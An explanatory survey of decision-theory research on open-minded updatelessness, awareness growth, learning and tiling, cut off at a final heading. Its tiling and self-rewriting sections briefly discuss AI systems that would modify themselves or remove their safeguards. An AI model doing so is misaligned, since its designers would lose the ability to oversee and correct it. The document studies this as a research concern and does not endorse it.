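Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), whose term "open-minded" Macé and colleagues adapted, give an example in *New theory about old evidence*. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of carrying it if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if the kitchen is careless. All five tests come back positive. The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive whatever she tested.

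Suppose she decides that she should have given contaminated strips a probability of one in a thousand before the first dish arrived, and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Adopting those numbers revises her prior. If she then conditions on the five positive tests, the probability of contaminated strips rises to about 86%. An updateful agent does both. An open-minded updateless agent revises its prior but does not condition on the results. It follows the policy that is best by the revised prior.

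### Closed and open minds

Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the point from which an agent judges its policies. A *closed-minded* agent ignores anything it thinks of after time 0 and keeps to its original policy. It will do badly if its prior left out something important. Sometimes its policy doesn't specify an action it can take, for example when a newly discovered rule forbids the move it planned. It might be open-minded in just those cases, or follow whichever permitted policy is closest to the old one.

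An agent has *open-minded priors* if, each time its awareness grows, it works out the prior it should have had at time 0 over everything it can now conceive of. It judges what it "should" have believed by its present standards, not those it had at time 0.

The main version of the proposal is *ex-ante optimal* open-minded updatelessness, where "ex ante" means judged in advance. Whenever the agent's awareness grows, it revises its prior in this way and switches to the policy that is best by the revised prior, among those still available. A policy is available if it is consistent with what the agent has done so far, so a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel can't switch to a policy of keeping it.

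Some philosophers have separately made similar proposals to replace ordinary conditioning with a rule based on "ur-priors", partly because ordinary conditioning has trouble with newly discovered theories. Meacham discusses these proposals in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. An ur-prior can be understood as the prior you should have had if you had been aware of more. Demski later used "open-minded" for a different proposal, in which the agent eventually learns from its observations.

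### A driver Alice had not thought of

In Macé and colleagues' example, Alice again plays Chicken against a perfect predictor, but at first she has thought only of the normal kind. She therefore chooses to always dare, certain that he will swerve.

Alice then sees the predictor dare, which her prior had ruled out. This makes her think of the crazy predictor, who dares whatever her policy is. The example leaves out the possibility that her senses are deceiving her and he really swerved. "Crazy" also covers a predictor who dares because he misread her policy. In a more realistic negotiation, the crazy predictor might be replaced by someone who has committed to a demand because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never come across.

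In an ordinary game, an agent's situation depends on what it has seen and done. Here it also depends on what the agent has thought of, so Alice's policy has to cover three situations:

1. She has seen a swerve and thinks only of the normal predictor.
2. She has seen a dare and still thinks only of the normal predictor.
3. She has seen a dare and has thought of the crazy predictor.

Alice has the second situation in mind when she first makes her plan, but she never reaches it, because seeing a dare always makes her think of the crazy predictor. Her choice in the third situation is therefore the one that matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the crazy predictor under her revised prior.

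| Once she has thought of the crazy predictor, Alice | Normal predictor's move | Alice's payoff against him | Her payoff against the crazy one | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps daring | Swerves | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerves | Dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

As before, swerving is better if $p$ is above 1/10, so Alice swerves if her revised prior is 30% but drives on and crashes if it is 5%.

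An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases. Even after apparently meeting a crazy predictor, the open-minded Alice swerves only if she thinks she should have expected such predictors to be fairly common.

The normal predictor can foresee how Alice would respond to thinking of the crazy predictor. If she would swerve, the normal predictor dares in order to make her think of it. She swerves, and he gets 0 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues call this awareness-growth exploitation. An agent is vulnerable to it if some type of opponent does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policies the agent then prefers do worse against that type than its earlier policies would have. Alice's new policy gets −1 against the normal predictor, while her earlier one would have gotten 0.

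### Optimal or unexploitable

A closed-minded Alice avoids this exploitation. She dares no matter what possibilities come to mind, so the normal predictor always gives way, but she crashes every time she meets the crazy predictor.

Macé and colleagues also define a less drastic alternative, *unexploitable* open-minded updatelessness. This agent revises its policy as the ex-ante optimal agent does, unless that would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies it already found acceptable before its awareness grew.

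In the Chicken example, the only unexploitable policy is to dare throughout. This is also the best policy by the revised prior when $p$ is below 1/10. When $p$ is above 1/10, the best policy is to swerve, and the normal predictor will exploit anyone who follows it. Therefore no rule for choosing policies can always be both optimal and unexploitable, since in this case it would have to recommend both swerving and daring.

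The same conflict can arise outside Chicken, but only if an opponent can reveal something that changes the agent's policy in the opponent's favour. The change must hurt the agent against that opponent but still be worthwhile on average over all the opponents the agent might have met.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. At $p$ = 30%, continuing to dare leaves Alice one point better off in the 70% of cases where she meets the normal predictor, and nine points worse off in the other 30%, so she loses two points on average by refusing to be exploited. This could happen in practice, because meeting the crazy predictor is one of the things that would make her think of him.

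They also compare her with an Alice who knew about both types from the start. At 30%, this Alice would swerve for anyone who dared, so the normal predictor would exploit her too. Becoming aware of the crazy predictor therefore leaves Alice no worse off than if she had always known about him. She loses an advantage she had only because of her ignorance. But if every predictor she meets is in fact normal, the closed-minded Alice gets 0 each time and the open-minded one gets −1.

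### Where the revised prior comes from

Whether Alice swerves depends on $p$, which the theory doesn't specify. Macé and colleagues assume some method for setting a prior for each state of awareness. They also leave aside how to set probabilities for mathematical facts. One commenter thought these problems should come first, because so much else depends on them.

The simplest method is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. With two types of predictor, $p$ is one half and Alice swerves. Macé and colleagues offer this only as an unrealistic illustration, and the answer depends on how Alice divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes ten types of driver, only one of which ignores her policy, the same principle gives $p$ = 1/10, which makes swerving and daring equally good. A somewhat more realistic method is for her to consider what kinds of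 evolutionary process might have shaped the other drivers, and how often these would produce a driver who is willing to crash. She might also give more weight to simpler hypotheses, but this is often too hard to compute.

The best-known rule for changing probabilities after awareness growth is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state a general form of it. Let $P$ be an agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and $P^+$ its probabilities afterwards. For any two basic propositions $A$ and $B$ that the agent was already aware of, that cannot both be true and that each had some probability,

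$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose you are going to the cinema and think that the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. You have considered only thrillers and comedies, and then you remember that it could be a drama. Under reverse Bayesianism, you should still think that German is twice as likely as French. This seems sensible, since a film's genre has nothing to do with its language.

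Even if the rule is correct, it doesn't help Alice. It preserves the ratios between old possibilities but puts no direct limit on how much probability a new one gets. Alice originally considered only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve, and she can set $p$ to 1% or 90% without breaking the rule.

There are also good reasons to doubt the rule. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, but that evening you see her going into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with their just being good friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

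A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, in which you first become aware of the party and keep the old ratios, then revise them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens to prompt the second step. They allow that the rule may be defensible in the narrower settings its supporters mostly have in mind, such as a choice between rival scientific theories.

Their objection could easily apply to Alice. Suppose she at first gave 80% probability to the normal predictor and 20% to a timid driver who swerves whatever she does. When she learns that some drivers dare regardless of her policy, she might reasonably conclude that drivers who ignore policies, including timid ones, are more common than she had thought. She would then no longer think the normal predictor four times as likely as the timid driver.

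In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) argues that no plausible restriction will rescue reverse Bayesianism. In one example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 20% in each case, the natural revisions are as follows.

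| | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord, 50% | Bob, 50% | Not considered |
| Singer, after | Landlord, 40% | Bob, 40% | Another tenant, 20% |
| Coin, before | Heads, 50% | Tails with a lion, 50% | Not considered |
| Coin, after | Heads, 50% | Tails with a lion, 30% | Tails with Stonehenge, 20% |

In both cases, you discover a second way for something to be true. A tenant other than Bob could be singing, and the coin could land tails without showing a lion. But the probability that the singer is a tenant should rise from 50% to 60%, while the probability of tails should stay at 50%. A rule that uses only the old probabilities gives the same answer in both cases, because those probabilities are identical. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism does even worse. You originally thought "a tenant is singing" exactly as likely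 as "Bob is singing", so keeping that ratio would give zero probability to the other tenant singing.

Mahtani thinks the missing information is in attitudes you already had towards possibilities you had not consciously considered. Meeting another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but it would astonish you in the home of close friends you have visited many times. This suggests that Alice could decide what her prior should have been by asking how surprised she would have been to meet a crazy driver. This may not work for ideas that are entirely new to her, and Mahtani does not try to explain those cases.

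Philosophers have not settled on a replacement. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's examples by separating a change in what an agent is aware of from the extension of its beliefs to cover the new possibilities. He argues that we need a theory of the change in awareness before we can state a rule for extending beliefs. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues instead that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because awareness growth can be understood as learning to draw finer distinctions. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that philosophers who study degrees of belief have no satisfactory account of how those degrees should respond to awareness growth.

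Being ready to add hypotheses can also interfere with learning. A standard Bayesian agent is almost certain to converge on the truth if it has a suitable list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that the agents Wenmackers and Romeijn describe lose this guarantee. People can keep proposing false hypotheses that fit the past data perfectly, and the agent may never stop being misled by them. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for data that came in before anyone proposed it. But under this rule, the food inspector would have to test more dishes before she could blame her strips.

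An open-minded updateless agent could have a similar problem if a rival keeps suggesting new types of opponent, each of which would justify a concession. The agent needs a way to give most of them very little probability.

### The objection that a revocable commitment is weak

One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* argued that in ordinary Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice believes she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. But if she can later back out and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will swerve and lose. The commenter added that a "crazy" opponent may be a normal one who committed first.

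The authors accept that an open-minded Alice will sometimes lose to opponents who exploit her. But she still maximises expected value according to the prior she now thinks she should have had, which they consider the right way to measure value. By that standard, keeping her commitment at $p$ = 30% loses her two points on average.

Much therefore depends on how accurate the revised prior is. Suppose only 2% of predictors are actually crazy, but Alice's revised prior is 30%. Daring would lose her an average of 0.2 points per meeting, while swerving loses her 1 point. She would have done better to follow the commenter's advice, even though she reasoned correctly from her revised prior.

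The commenter also suggested that Alice could avoid the problem by allowing for unforeseen possibilities from the start, using what philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis: the hypothesis that none of her specific hypotheses is true. For example, she might assign a 20% probability to the other driver being of a kind she hasn't thought of, and guess that half of such drivers would never give way. This would put the chance of a fixed darer at 10%, which is the threshold. The authors agree that she should include a catch-all and that it might prevent some bad commitments.

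However, it is hard to see where the guess of one half would come from. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all no definite probability or predictions, since it is only the denial of the other hypotheses. A catch-all also doesn't settle what Alice should do once she has thought of the crazy predictor in particular. She still has to choose between judging her policy by her original prior and judging it by the one she thinks she should have had.

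### Racing to change each other's priors

Kokotajlo raised a different objection in the comments, that agents could race to influence what others are aware of. An agent might commit to some bizarre strategy so that others would think of that possibility, add it to their priors and give in. He imagined someone threatening an open-minded agent because, although the agent won't update on the threat, its awareness will grow and it will give in anyway. He asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation.

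Advocates of this approach replied that revising a prior gives other agents a reason to tell you only things you would have wanted to be aware of from the start. They also said that it removes a reason to avoid thinking. An agent that judges its policy by a narrow original prior may be afraid to think further, while an open-minded agent judges its policy by what it would have chosen with greater awareness.

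Kokotajlo found it plausible that changing someone's revised prior is harder than changing their updated beliefs. If an agent has already thought of a kind of behaviour, seeing it won't affect the prior. He still doubted that this would solve the whole problem.

The Chicken example suggests that he is right on both counts. Anyone who dares first can make an updateful Alice swerve. A dare makes the open-minded Alice swerve only if her revised prior for the crazy predictor is above 1/10, and once she has thought of that predictor, further dares make no difference. But this protection depends on how she sets her priors. If she considers the two types equally likely, a single dare raises $p$ from 0 to 1/2.

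Kokotajlo also wondered whether the problem would return for mathematical facts. Suppose an agent thinks of a mathematical statement for the first time and immediately finds a proof. To be open-minded, it would have to work out what probability it should have given the statement before it had the proof, and nobody knows how to do this. The authors agreed that this was a problem, but thought it affected every decision theory that uses priors over mathematical facts.

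### Reasons to close one's mind

An open-minded agent might prefer to turn itself into a closed-minded agent that follows a known policy from then on. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if at least one of three conditions held.

1. Being open-minded takes more computation than being closed-minded. In a race, an agent with little time or computing power might fix its policy just to avoid the work of revising it, even if it has no wish to intimidate anyone.

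2. The agent expects that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Rivals who try to manipulate its thinking would give it a reason to expect this. The prospect of losing a point to the normal predictor would not, as long as the agent trusts the way it would revise its prior.

3. Others treat a closed-minded agent differently. A fixed policy may be easier to simulate than one that depends on what the agent thinks of next, so it may be a more effective commitment. This is the condition most likely to restart the race, because each agent then gains by closing its mind before the others have predicted what it will do.

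Macé and colleagues have not modelled this decision formally. To do so, they would have to represent what an agent believes about its own future beliefs, including beliefs about things it can't yet conceive of.

The third condition is particularly troubling because closing one's mind looks safest to an agent that has thought of very little. Before Alice thinks of the crazy predictor, she is certain that always daring will get her 0. If she suspects that some future thought might make her swerve, fixing her policy now seems to protect her with no downside. A second driver who is just as unaware could reason the same way, and the two would then crash.

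One remedy would be for agents to keep revising how they set priors as well as what the priors cover. A young AI system might have a prior based on no good principle, and later discover a principle it would rather have used. Macé and colleagues would like to extend their framework to allow for this, but they aren't sure that suitable principles exist for setting priors over mathematical facts. They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values.

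### What kind of solution it is

Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to work within the trade-off between learning and keeping bargaining power rather than remove it. In his view, the aim is to identify partial commitments that look reliably beneficial, given what we currently know about game theory. He noted that others disagreed and that the debate was continuing.

A reply to Soto defended open-minded updatelessness as a standard for judging choices, and distinguished two cases. In the first, the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as other agents who would punish open-mindedness. If these harms are likely enough, the standard itself recommends that the agent stop being open-minded, so such cases are not counterexamples. In the second, the agent knows of no specific reason. Assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would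 then be arbitrary, and the agent may as well stay open-minded.

This is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it doesn't answer most of Soto's point. An agent that knows about commitment races already has a specific reason to consider closing its mind, which is that others may give way to a fixed policy. If its current prior makes that likely enough, then under open-minded updatelessness it should fix its policy immediately, before it has thought of the rivals who won't give way.

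## Updateless agents that eventually learn

An open-minded updateless agent revises its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, but not when it observes one it had already considered. If it considered every relevant possibility at the start, it would never revise its prior. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that such an agent may never learn which problem it faces, and looks for conditions under which it eventually would.

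Updateless agents learn in some circumstances. In Dai's urn example, the best policy was to change the forecast after every draw. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which the value of learning depends on how Omega predicts. Omega picks a coin with a uniformly random bias and lets you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one version, Omega rewards you on tails if you would have paid on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. Your best policy is to use the practice tosses to estimate the bias and refuse to pay if the probability of heads is above 10/11, as it is after ten heads in a row.

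In the other version, your chance of a reward on tails is the total probability that you would pay, across all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should pay no matter which practice tosses you saw, because refusing would also cost you money in worlds where they went differently. Demski worries about responses like this one, which matter in worlds the agent has already ruled out.

### The same coin every week

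Suppose Omega's coin lands heads and you pay the $100. A week later Omega returns, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the same toss. It will come back every week for ever. If the coin had landed tails, it would have given you $1,000 in every week in which you would have paid on heads. (Demski's version has a $10,000 prize.)

Assume that you can afford this, that each dollar is worth the same to you, and that you multiply the value of money by $\delta$, a number slightly below 1, for each week you have to wait for it. By the prior, a policy of paying for the first $k$ weeks and then stopping is worth

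$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \delta^t \left( \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1000) \right) = 450 \cdot \frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}.$$

This rises with $k$, so the best policy is never to stop. After a hundred weeks, an updateless agent has paid $10,000 and has known for almost two years that the coin landed heads. It keeps paying because its calculation still assigns tails a probability of one half.

Demski suspects that many people who would willingly pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. For anyone who wouldn't feel foolish, he suggests replacing the coin with a digit of pi. One reader objected that the case is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and that someone who accepts the first argument for paying has no obvious reason to reject this one. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and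 thought his other example made the point better.

### Lizard World

Outside a thought experiment, an agent would already have gathered evidence about the problem it faces. That evidence would be enough for an updateful agent, but an updateless agent also needs a prior that contains nothing else that would influence its choice.

Demski's example of such an interfering possibility is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward anyone whose policy is to do what an updateful agent would do, which includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. Let $\lambda$ be the prior probability of ending up in Lizard World rather than on Earth, and let $R$ be the reward in dollars. Then

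$$\text{pay on Earth: } 450(1-\lambda), \qquad \text{refuse on Earth: } \lambda R.$$

Demski sets $\lambda$ at one half, so the agent refuses to pay Omega if the lizards offer more than $450. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, they have to offer about $450 million.

The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega, but here the agent already has the evidence to dismiss Lizard World. It may have lived on Earth for forty years without seeing a lizard. An updateful agent would have stopped taking Lizard World into account on its first day, but the updateless agent still gives it its original weight.

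A designer can't easily exclude all such worlds from the prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about surroundings that nobody described to it in advance, and a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some probability to very many strange worlds. Demski therefore expects an updateless agent with a broad prior to follow the arbitrary wishes of imaginary creatures and probably not to learn.

One reader objected that any Bayesian agent can have this sort of trouble. For example, it might start out believing that a God who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but replied that an updateless agent also has the problem of Lizard World. An agent may never see evidence against such a God. It can look around and see that it isn't in Lizard World, but only an updateful agent acts on that observation.

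Another reader pointed out that the prior may also contain worlds that punish what the lizards reward. If the two kinds balance, they have no effect. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but thought an exact balance was unlikely. He still expected that in many situations, imaginary worlds would influence the agent more than its knowledge of the actual one.

### Two conditions for learning

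Let $P_0$ be the agent's original prior, and let $P_n$ be that prior updated on everything the agent has observed by time $n$. Demski defines two conditions.

**Learning-UDT.** For every $n$, there is a time $t_n$ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to $P_n$.

**Eventual Learning.** At each time $t$, the agent follows UDT with the prior $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ never decreases and eventually passes every number.

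Under Eventual Learning, the agent's prior can lag behind its observations but keeps advancing. If $f(t) = t - 52$, with time in weeks, the agent judges its policies by the beliefs it held a year ago (and by $P_0$ during its first year). The function $f$ serves a similar purpose to the early stage in Demski's policy-selection method, but it covers the agent's observations as well as its calculations. The definition doesn't require a lag, so a fully updateful agent, with $f(t) = t$, also satisfies it.

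Learning-UDT instead requires the agent to eventually act optimally by its original prior, since the condition applies to $n = 0$, and also by $P_1$, $P_2$ and all the rest. This is possible only if the same decisions are eventually optimal by all of these priors. An agent can't meet the condition just by switching from one prior to the next, because it must still act optimally by the earlier ones.

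In the repeated mugging, the agent learns in the first week that the coin landed heads. It should pay in every later week according to $P_0$ but refuse according to $P_1$, so no agent that starts with even odds can satisfy Learning-UDT there. The conflict disappears if Omega tosses a new coin each week, because $P_n$ contains no information about coins tossed after time $n$. The table assumes that no lizards interfere and that the agent has had time to learn how Omega's game works.

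| Agent | One coin for ever, landed heads | A new coin each week |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Never pays | Never pays on heads |
| Strictly updateless | Pays every week | Pays on every heads |
| Eventual Learning, one-year lag | Pays for 52 weeks, then stops | Pays on every heads |
| Learning-UDT | No policy satisfies it | Pays on every heads |

The third row is the compromise Demski has in mind. The agent loses $5,200 to the single coin and then accepts that it landed heads. With new coins, its year-old beliefs reflect plenty of experience with Omega but not the latest toss, so it pays and gains $450 a week on average.

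Demski also states that an agent satisfies Learning-UDT if it satisfies Eventual Learning and remains optimal by its original prior. This seems to need a further assumption, because two imaginary worlds can offset each other. Suppose one rewards paying and the other punishes it, and the agent rules out the first on day one and the second on day two. Paying can then be best by $P_0$ and $P_2$ but not by $P_1$, when only the punishing world of the two remains. An agent that moves straight from $P_0$ to $P_2$ and always pays would satisfy Eventual Learning and remain optimal by $P_0$, but it would not satisfy Learning-UDT.

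It is an open problem whether an agent can have a prior that is broad enough to learn from and still satisfies Learning-UDT. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that standard applications of UDT assume an ability to learn that the theory does not provide. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

One critic thought Demski was still hoping to have his cake and eat it. Demski replied that someone with several cakes can eat some and keep others, as an agent does when it pays Omega for a limited number of weeks. The critic accepted this but pointed out that in any one week the agent still either acts on its knowledge of the coin or doesn't. Eventual Learning only divides the weeks between the two.

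### The incentive to stop learning

The main objection is that partial updating may not last. Before the coin lands, the agent with a one-year lag can foresee that it will pay for 52 weeks and then stop. By its current beliefs, each further year of payments would be worth 52 × $450 = $23,400 (ignoring the discount for waiting), so it would like to rewrite itself to keep paying. If it can, it will become an agent that never takes the toss into account.

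The resulting agent may not follow textbook UDT. Soares and Fallenstein worked out that a causal decision theory agent able to rewrite itself at time $t$ would choose a successor that from then on picks the actions that look best by the causal picture its predecessor had at $t$. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that an evidential agent's replacement would try to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with its predecessor's at the moment of rewriting, but would not cooperate in the same way with agents that became correlated with it later.

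A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that agents will often make themselves updateless. An agent may expect its later self to be better at working out what to do, but to act against its present preferences if it updates. Committing to a fixed policy would waste the later self's abilities, so the agent does better to make that self updateless. The commenter concludes that most agents will descend from ones that made themselves updateless or were built that way.

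A designer could instead keep UDT and choose a prior that limits how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. This would avoid the learning problem, but the designer would need to justify the limit. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay says this amounts to advising people to be delusional unless reality has the same limit. Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or the repeated mugging.

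Demski compares the limit to a common assumption in research on learning, that the environment has no traps, or mistakes the agent can't recover from. Nobody believes this about the real world, but researchers assume it because an agent can't safely learn by trying things if any of them might be fatal. Demski also suspects that a limited agent can hold only finitely many beliefs about links between worlds at a time, so some of the limit might arise without anyone imposing it.

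He responds to the main objection by arguing that the critic is too confident in strict updatelessness. In 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would keep its own design. He thinks an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. And if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent should see it too and would have a reason to change.

That reply weakens the critic's alternative but doesn't remove the incentive, because the lagging agent expects to gain $23,400 from another year of payments whether or not a strictly updateless agent is stable. To answer the objection, Demski has to explain why an agent might not trust the prior that makes the rewrite look profitable.

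### Not knowing which prior is right

The critic says that an agent must trust its prior because this is the most accurate description of the world it can give. One argument for this is that if an agent uses its own beliefs to judge how useful different sets of beliefs would be for its future decisions, it will usually rate its own highest.

Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what he believes. In that case, she should adopt whatever probability she learns he assigns:

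$$P_{\text{Alice}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(X) = y\big) = y.$$

The critic replies that Alice is then just treating Bob's opinion as evidence, so she needs no separate procedure for changing her prior. But to do that, she would have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might hold. This may be impossible if his beliefs are as complex as hers, and her own future beliefs may be even more complex.

Demski's main argument is about designers of an AI system who know exactly what people value, have a working version of UDT, and only need to choose a prior. If the prior is too broad, the system will sacrifice real benefits for the sake of worlds like Lizard World. If it already contains too much knowledge, the system will turn down bargains between possible worlds that people would endorse. The designers should give the system the human prior, but they don't know exactly what that is.

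Suppose the designers have narrowed the prior down to two candidates, A and B, and the system will be able to discover which is right. If A is right, giving B half the weight would lead to catastrophe, so the designers would want the system to find out that A is right and drop B. The system should therefore be updateful about which prior is correct, even if it then uses that prior to choose policies updatelessly.

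A reader asked why ordinary UDT wouldn't do this already, since a good policy would be to find the answer and act on it. Demski replied with an example in which an AI system doesn't know whether people ultimately value rainbows or puppies, and gives each a probability of one half. It can make 100 points' worth of rainbows or 90 points' worth of puppies. Under an ordinary hypothesis, only what the system makes in the world where that hypothesis is true has value. Demski also considers hypotheses he calls nosy neighbours, under which what the system makes in the other possible world matters just as much.

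| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the best policy is to learn what people value and provide it, but with nosy neighbours it is to make rainbows whatever the system learns. Demski doesn't insist that nosy neighbours are sensible hypotheses, but he worries that a broad prior will include many that aren't, and that it is hard to exclude them all without learning.

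He thinks people are in the same position as the system, because they are still working out which prior to use. This uncertainty is broader than awareness growth, since someone may have thought of all the relevant possibilities and still be unsure how to weigh them. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he describes open-minded updatelessness as a way for one agent to act on behalf of another whose prior it doesn't know.

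However, it is hard to say what makes a prior correct. Omega's coin landed heads, so the most accurate probability of tails is zero, yet the argument for paying relies on a prior that gives tails a probability of one half. Demski suggests calling a coin fair if it belongs naturally to a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and contain no other pattern the agent could exploit. That standard might justify giving tails a probability of one half and Lizard World a probability near zero, but he hasn't worked it out for priors in general.

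The critic from the discussion about cakes also asked why updating on this one question should be safe. Another agent could punish Alice for changing her mind about which prior she endorses, just as it could punish her for learning anything else. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when it does.

### Tiling

An agent's design *tiles* if the agent would choose to keep it when given the chance to change it. The name comes from the way a tiling repeats a pattern across a surface. Tiling is closely related to the philosophical question of whether a decision theory recommends itself. For AI safety, the concern is that a system that would remove its safeguards if it could is in effect working against its designers, even if it never gets the chance.

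Demski and colleagues treat tiling as a matter of trust between an agent's earlier and later selves. The earlier self trusts the later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self. Their result for UDT 1.1 depends on assuming that only outward behaviour affects the payoff. For any policy under which a robot rewires itself, there is another under which it only pretends to use the soldering iron and then behaves as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are worth the same, so rewiring is never strictly better.

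UDT 1.0 is the more interesting case because it chooses one action at a time and so has later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues' first proof rules out coordination failures, which they consider close to assuming the conclusion. They offer a second proof with five more detailed assumptions.

1. Each act of self-modification changes the agent's response to just one other situation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
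2. Changing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to change it when the agent would have responded in the new way anyway.
3. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the other situation, though it need not know which action it will take there.
4. It is certain that the action it will choose there on its own is also the one it would pick if it chose its responses to both situations together.
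5. It expects "whatever action that joint choice picks" to be worth at least as much as the best specific action it can name.

Under the second assumption, a self-modification can be treated as a pair of ordinary responses. The fifth assumption implies that the best such pair is worth no more than the agent expects from a joint choice. The third and fourth imply that the agent's later self will make the same choice on its own. The agent therefore gains nothing by imposing a response in advance.

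The fifth assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The second assumption is also questionable. Building on Finnveden's argument, a commenter asked whether a person who programs an AI system to do something influences the same agents as the system does when it acts a thousand years later. The person's choice probably resembles those of other humans, while the system's may resemble those of other advanced AI systems. Demski agreed that ruling out such differences requires a big assumption, but he expected any defence of UDT to need one.

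Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a follow-up called *Communication & Trust* no longer treats self-modification as a special action that always works, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the fifth assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Its main result still needs structural conditions, including that the agent's choices in two situations are statistically independent.

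The theorems in *Understanding Trust* use one prior for every decision, so they don't cover an Eventual Learning agent, whose prior keeps changing. If anything, they support Demski's critic, because they show that under generous assumptions an agent with a fixed prior has no reason to rewrite itself, while the agent with a one-year lag clearly does in the repeated mugging. But the theorems would hold just as well if the fixed prior were absurd.

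Demski now gives less attention to combining UDT with learning, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme. He studies trust between updateful learners, which he considers somewhat closer to what happens at leading AI companies.

### The lag in a commitment race

In a commitment race, the lag determines which of a rival's commitments an agent ignores. Suppose Alice judges her policies by what she believed 30 days ago, and she will play Chicken with Bob on day 100. If she learns by day 70 that he has committed to daring, her prior includes this when they meet, and she swerves. If she learns it on day 71, she ignores it and dares. Bob still gains by committing early, but he has to make sure she hears about it at least 30 days before they meet.

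If Alice and Bob play every day, Bob can wait until her prior reflects his behaviour. Suppose he dares from the start, and she dares for 30 days before his behaviour enters her prior, after which she always swerves. He loses 300 points in crashes, whereas giving way would have lost him one point a day, so he breaks even after 300 days. If Bob values each day's result 1% less than the day before's, exploiting Alice is worthwhile only if his behaviour enters her prior within ten days.

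But with a longer lag, Alice also takes longer to correct her mistakes. If under her prior 5% of drivers never give way, and the true share is 30%, she loses an extra two points per meeting on average by always daring. Even if she discovers the true share on the first day, with a 30-day lag she will lose about 60 points before she acts on it.

Two lagging agents can also race over the lag itself. Suppose Alice's lag is 30 days and Bob's is 20, and each dares until the other's daring enters their own prior. They crash daily for 20 days, and then Bob begins to swerve. If Bob's lag had been 40 days, they would have crashed daily for 30 days, and then Alice would have begun to swerve instead. Each does better with the longer lag, as long as the other's is short enough, so each has a reason to commit to a long lag before learning the other's choice.

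No one has proposed a rule for setting the lag. Eventual Learning requires only that the prior keep advancing in the long run, but an agent may have to settle an important negotiation just once, early on. The condition then allows it to use any prior from its oldest to its newest, so it could ignore everything it has learned about its rival or act on all of it.

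## Choosing a policy by bargaining between hypotheses

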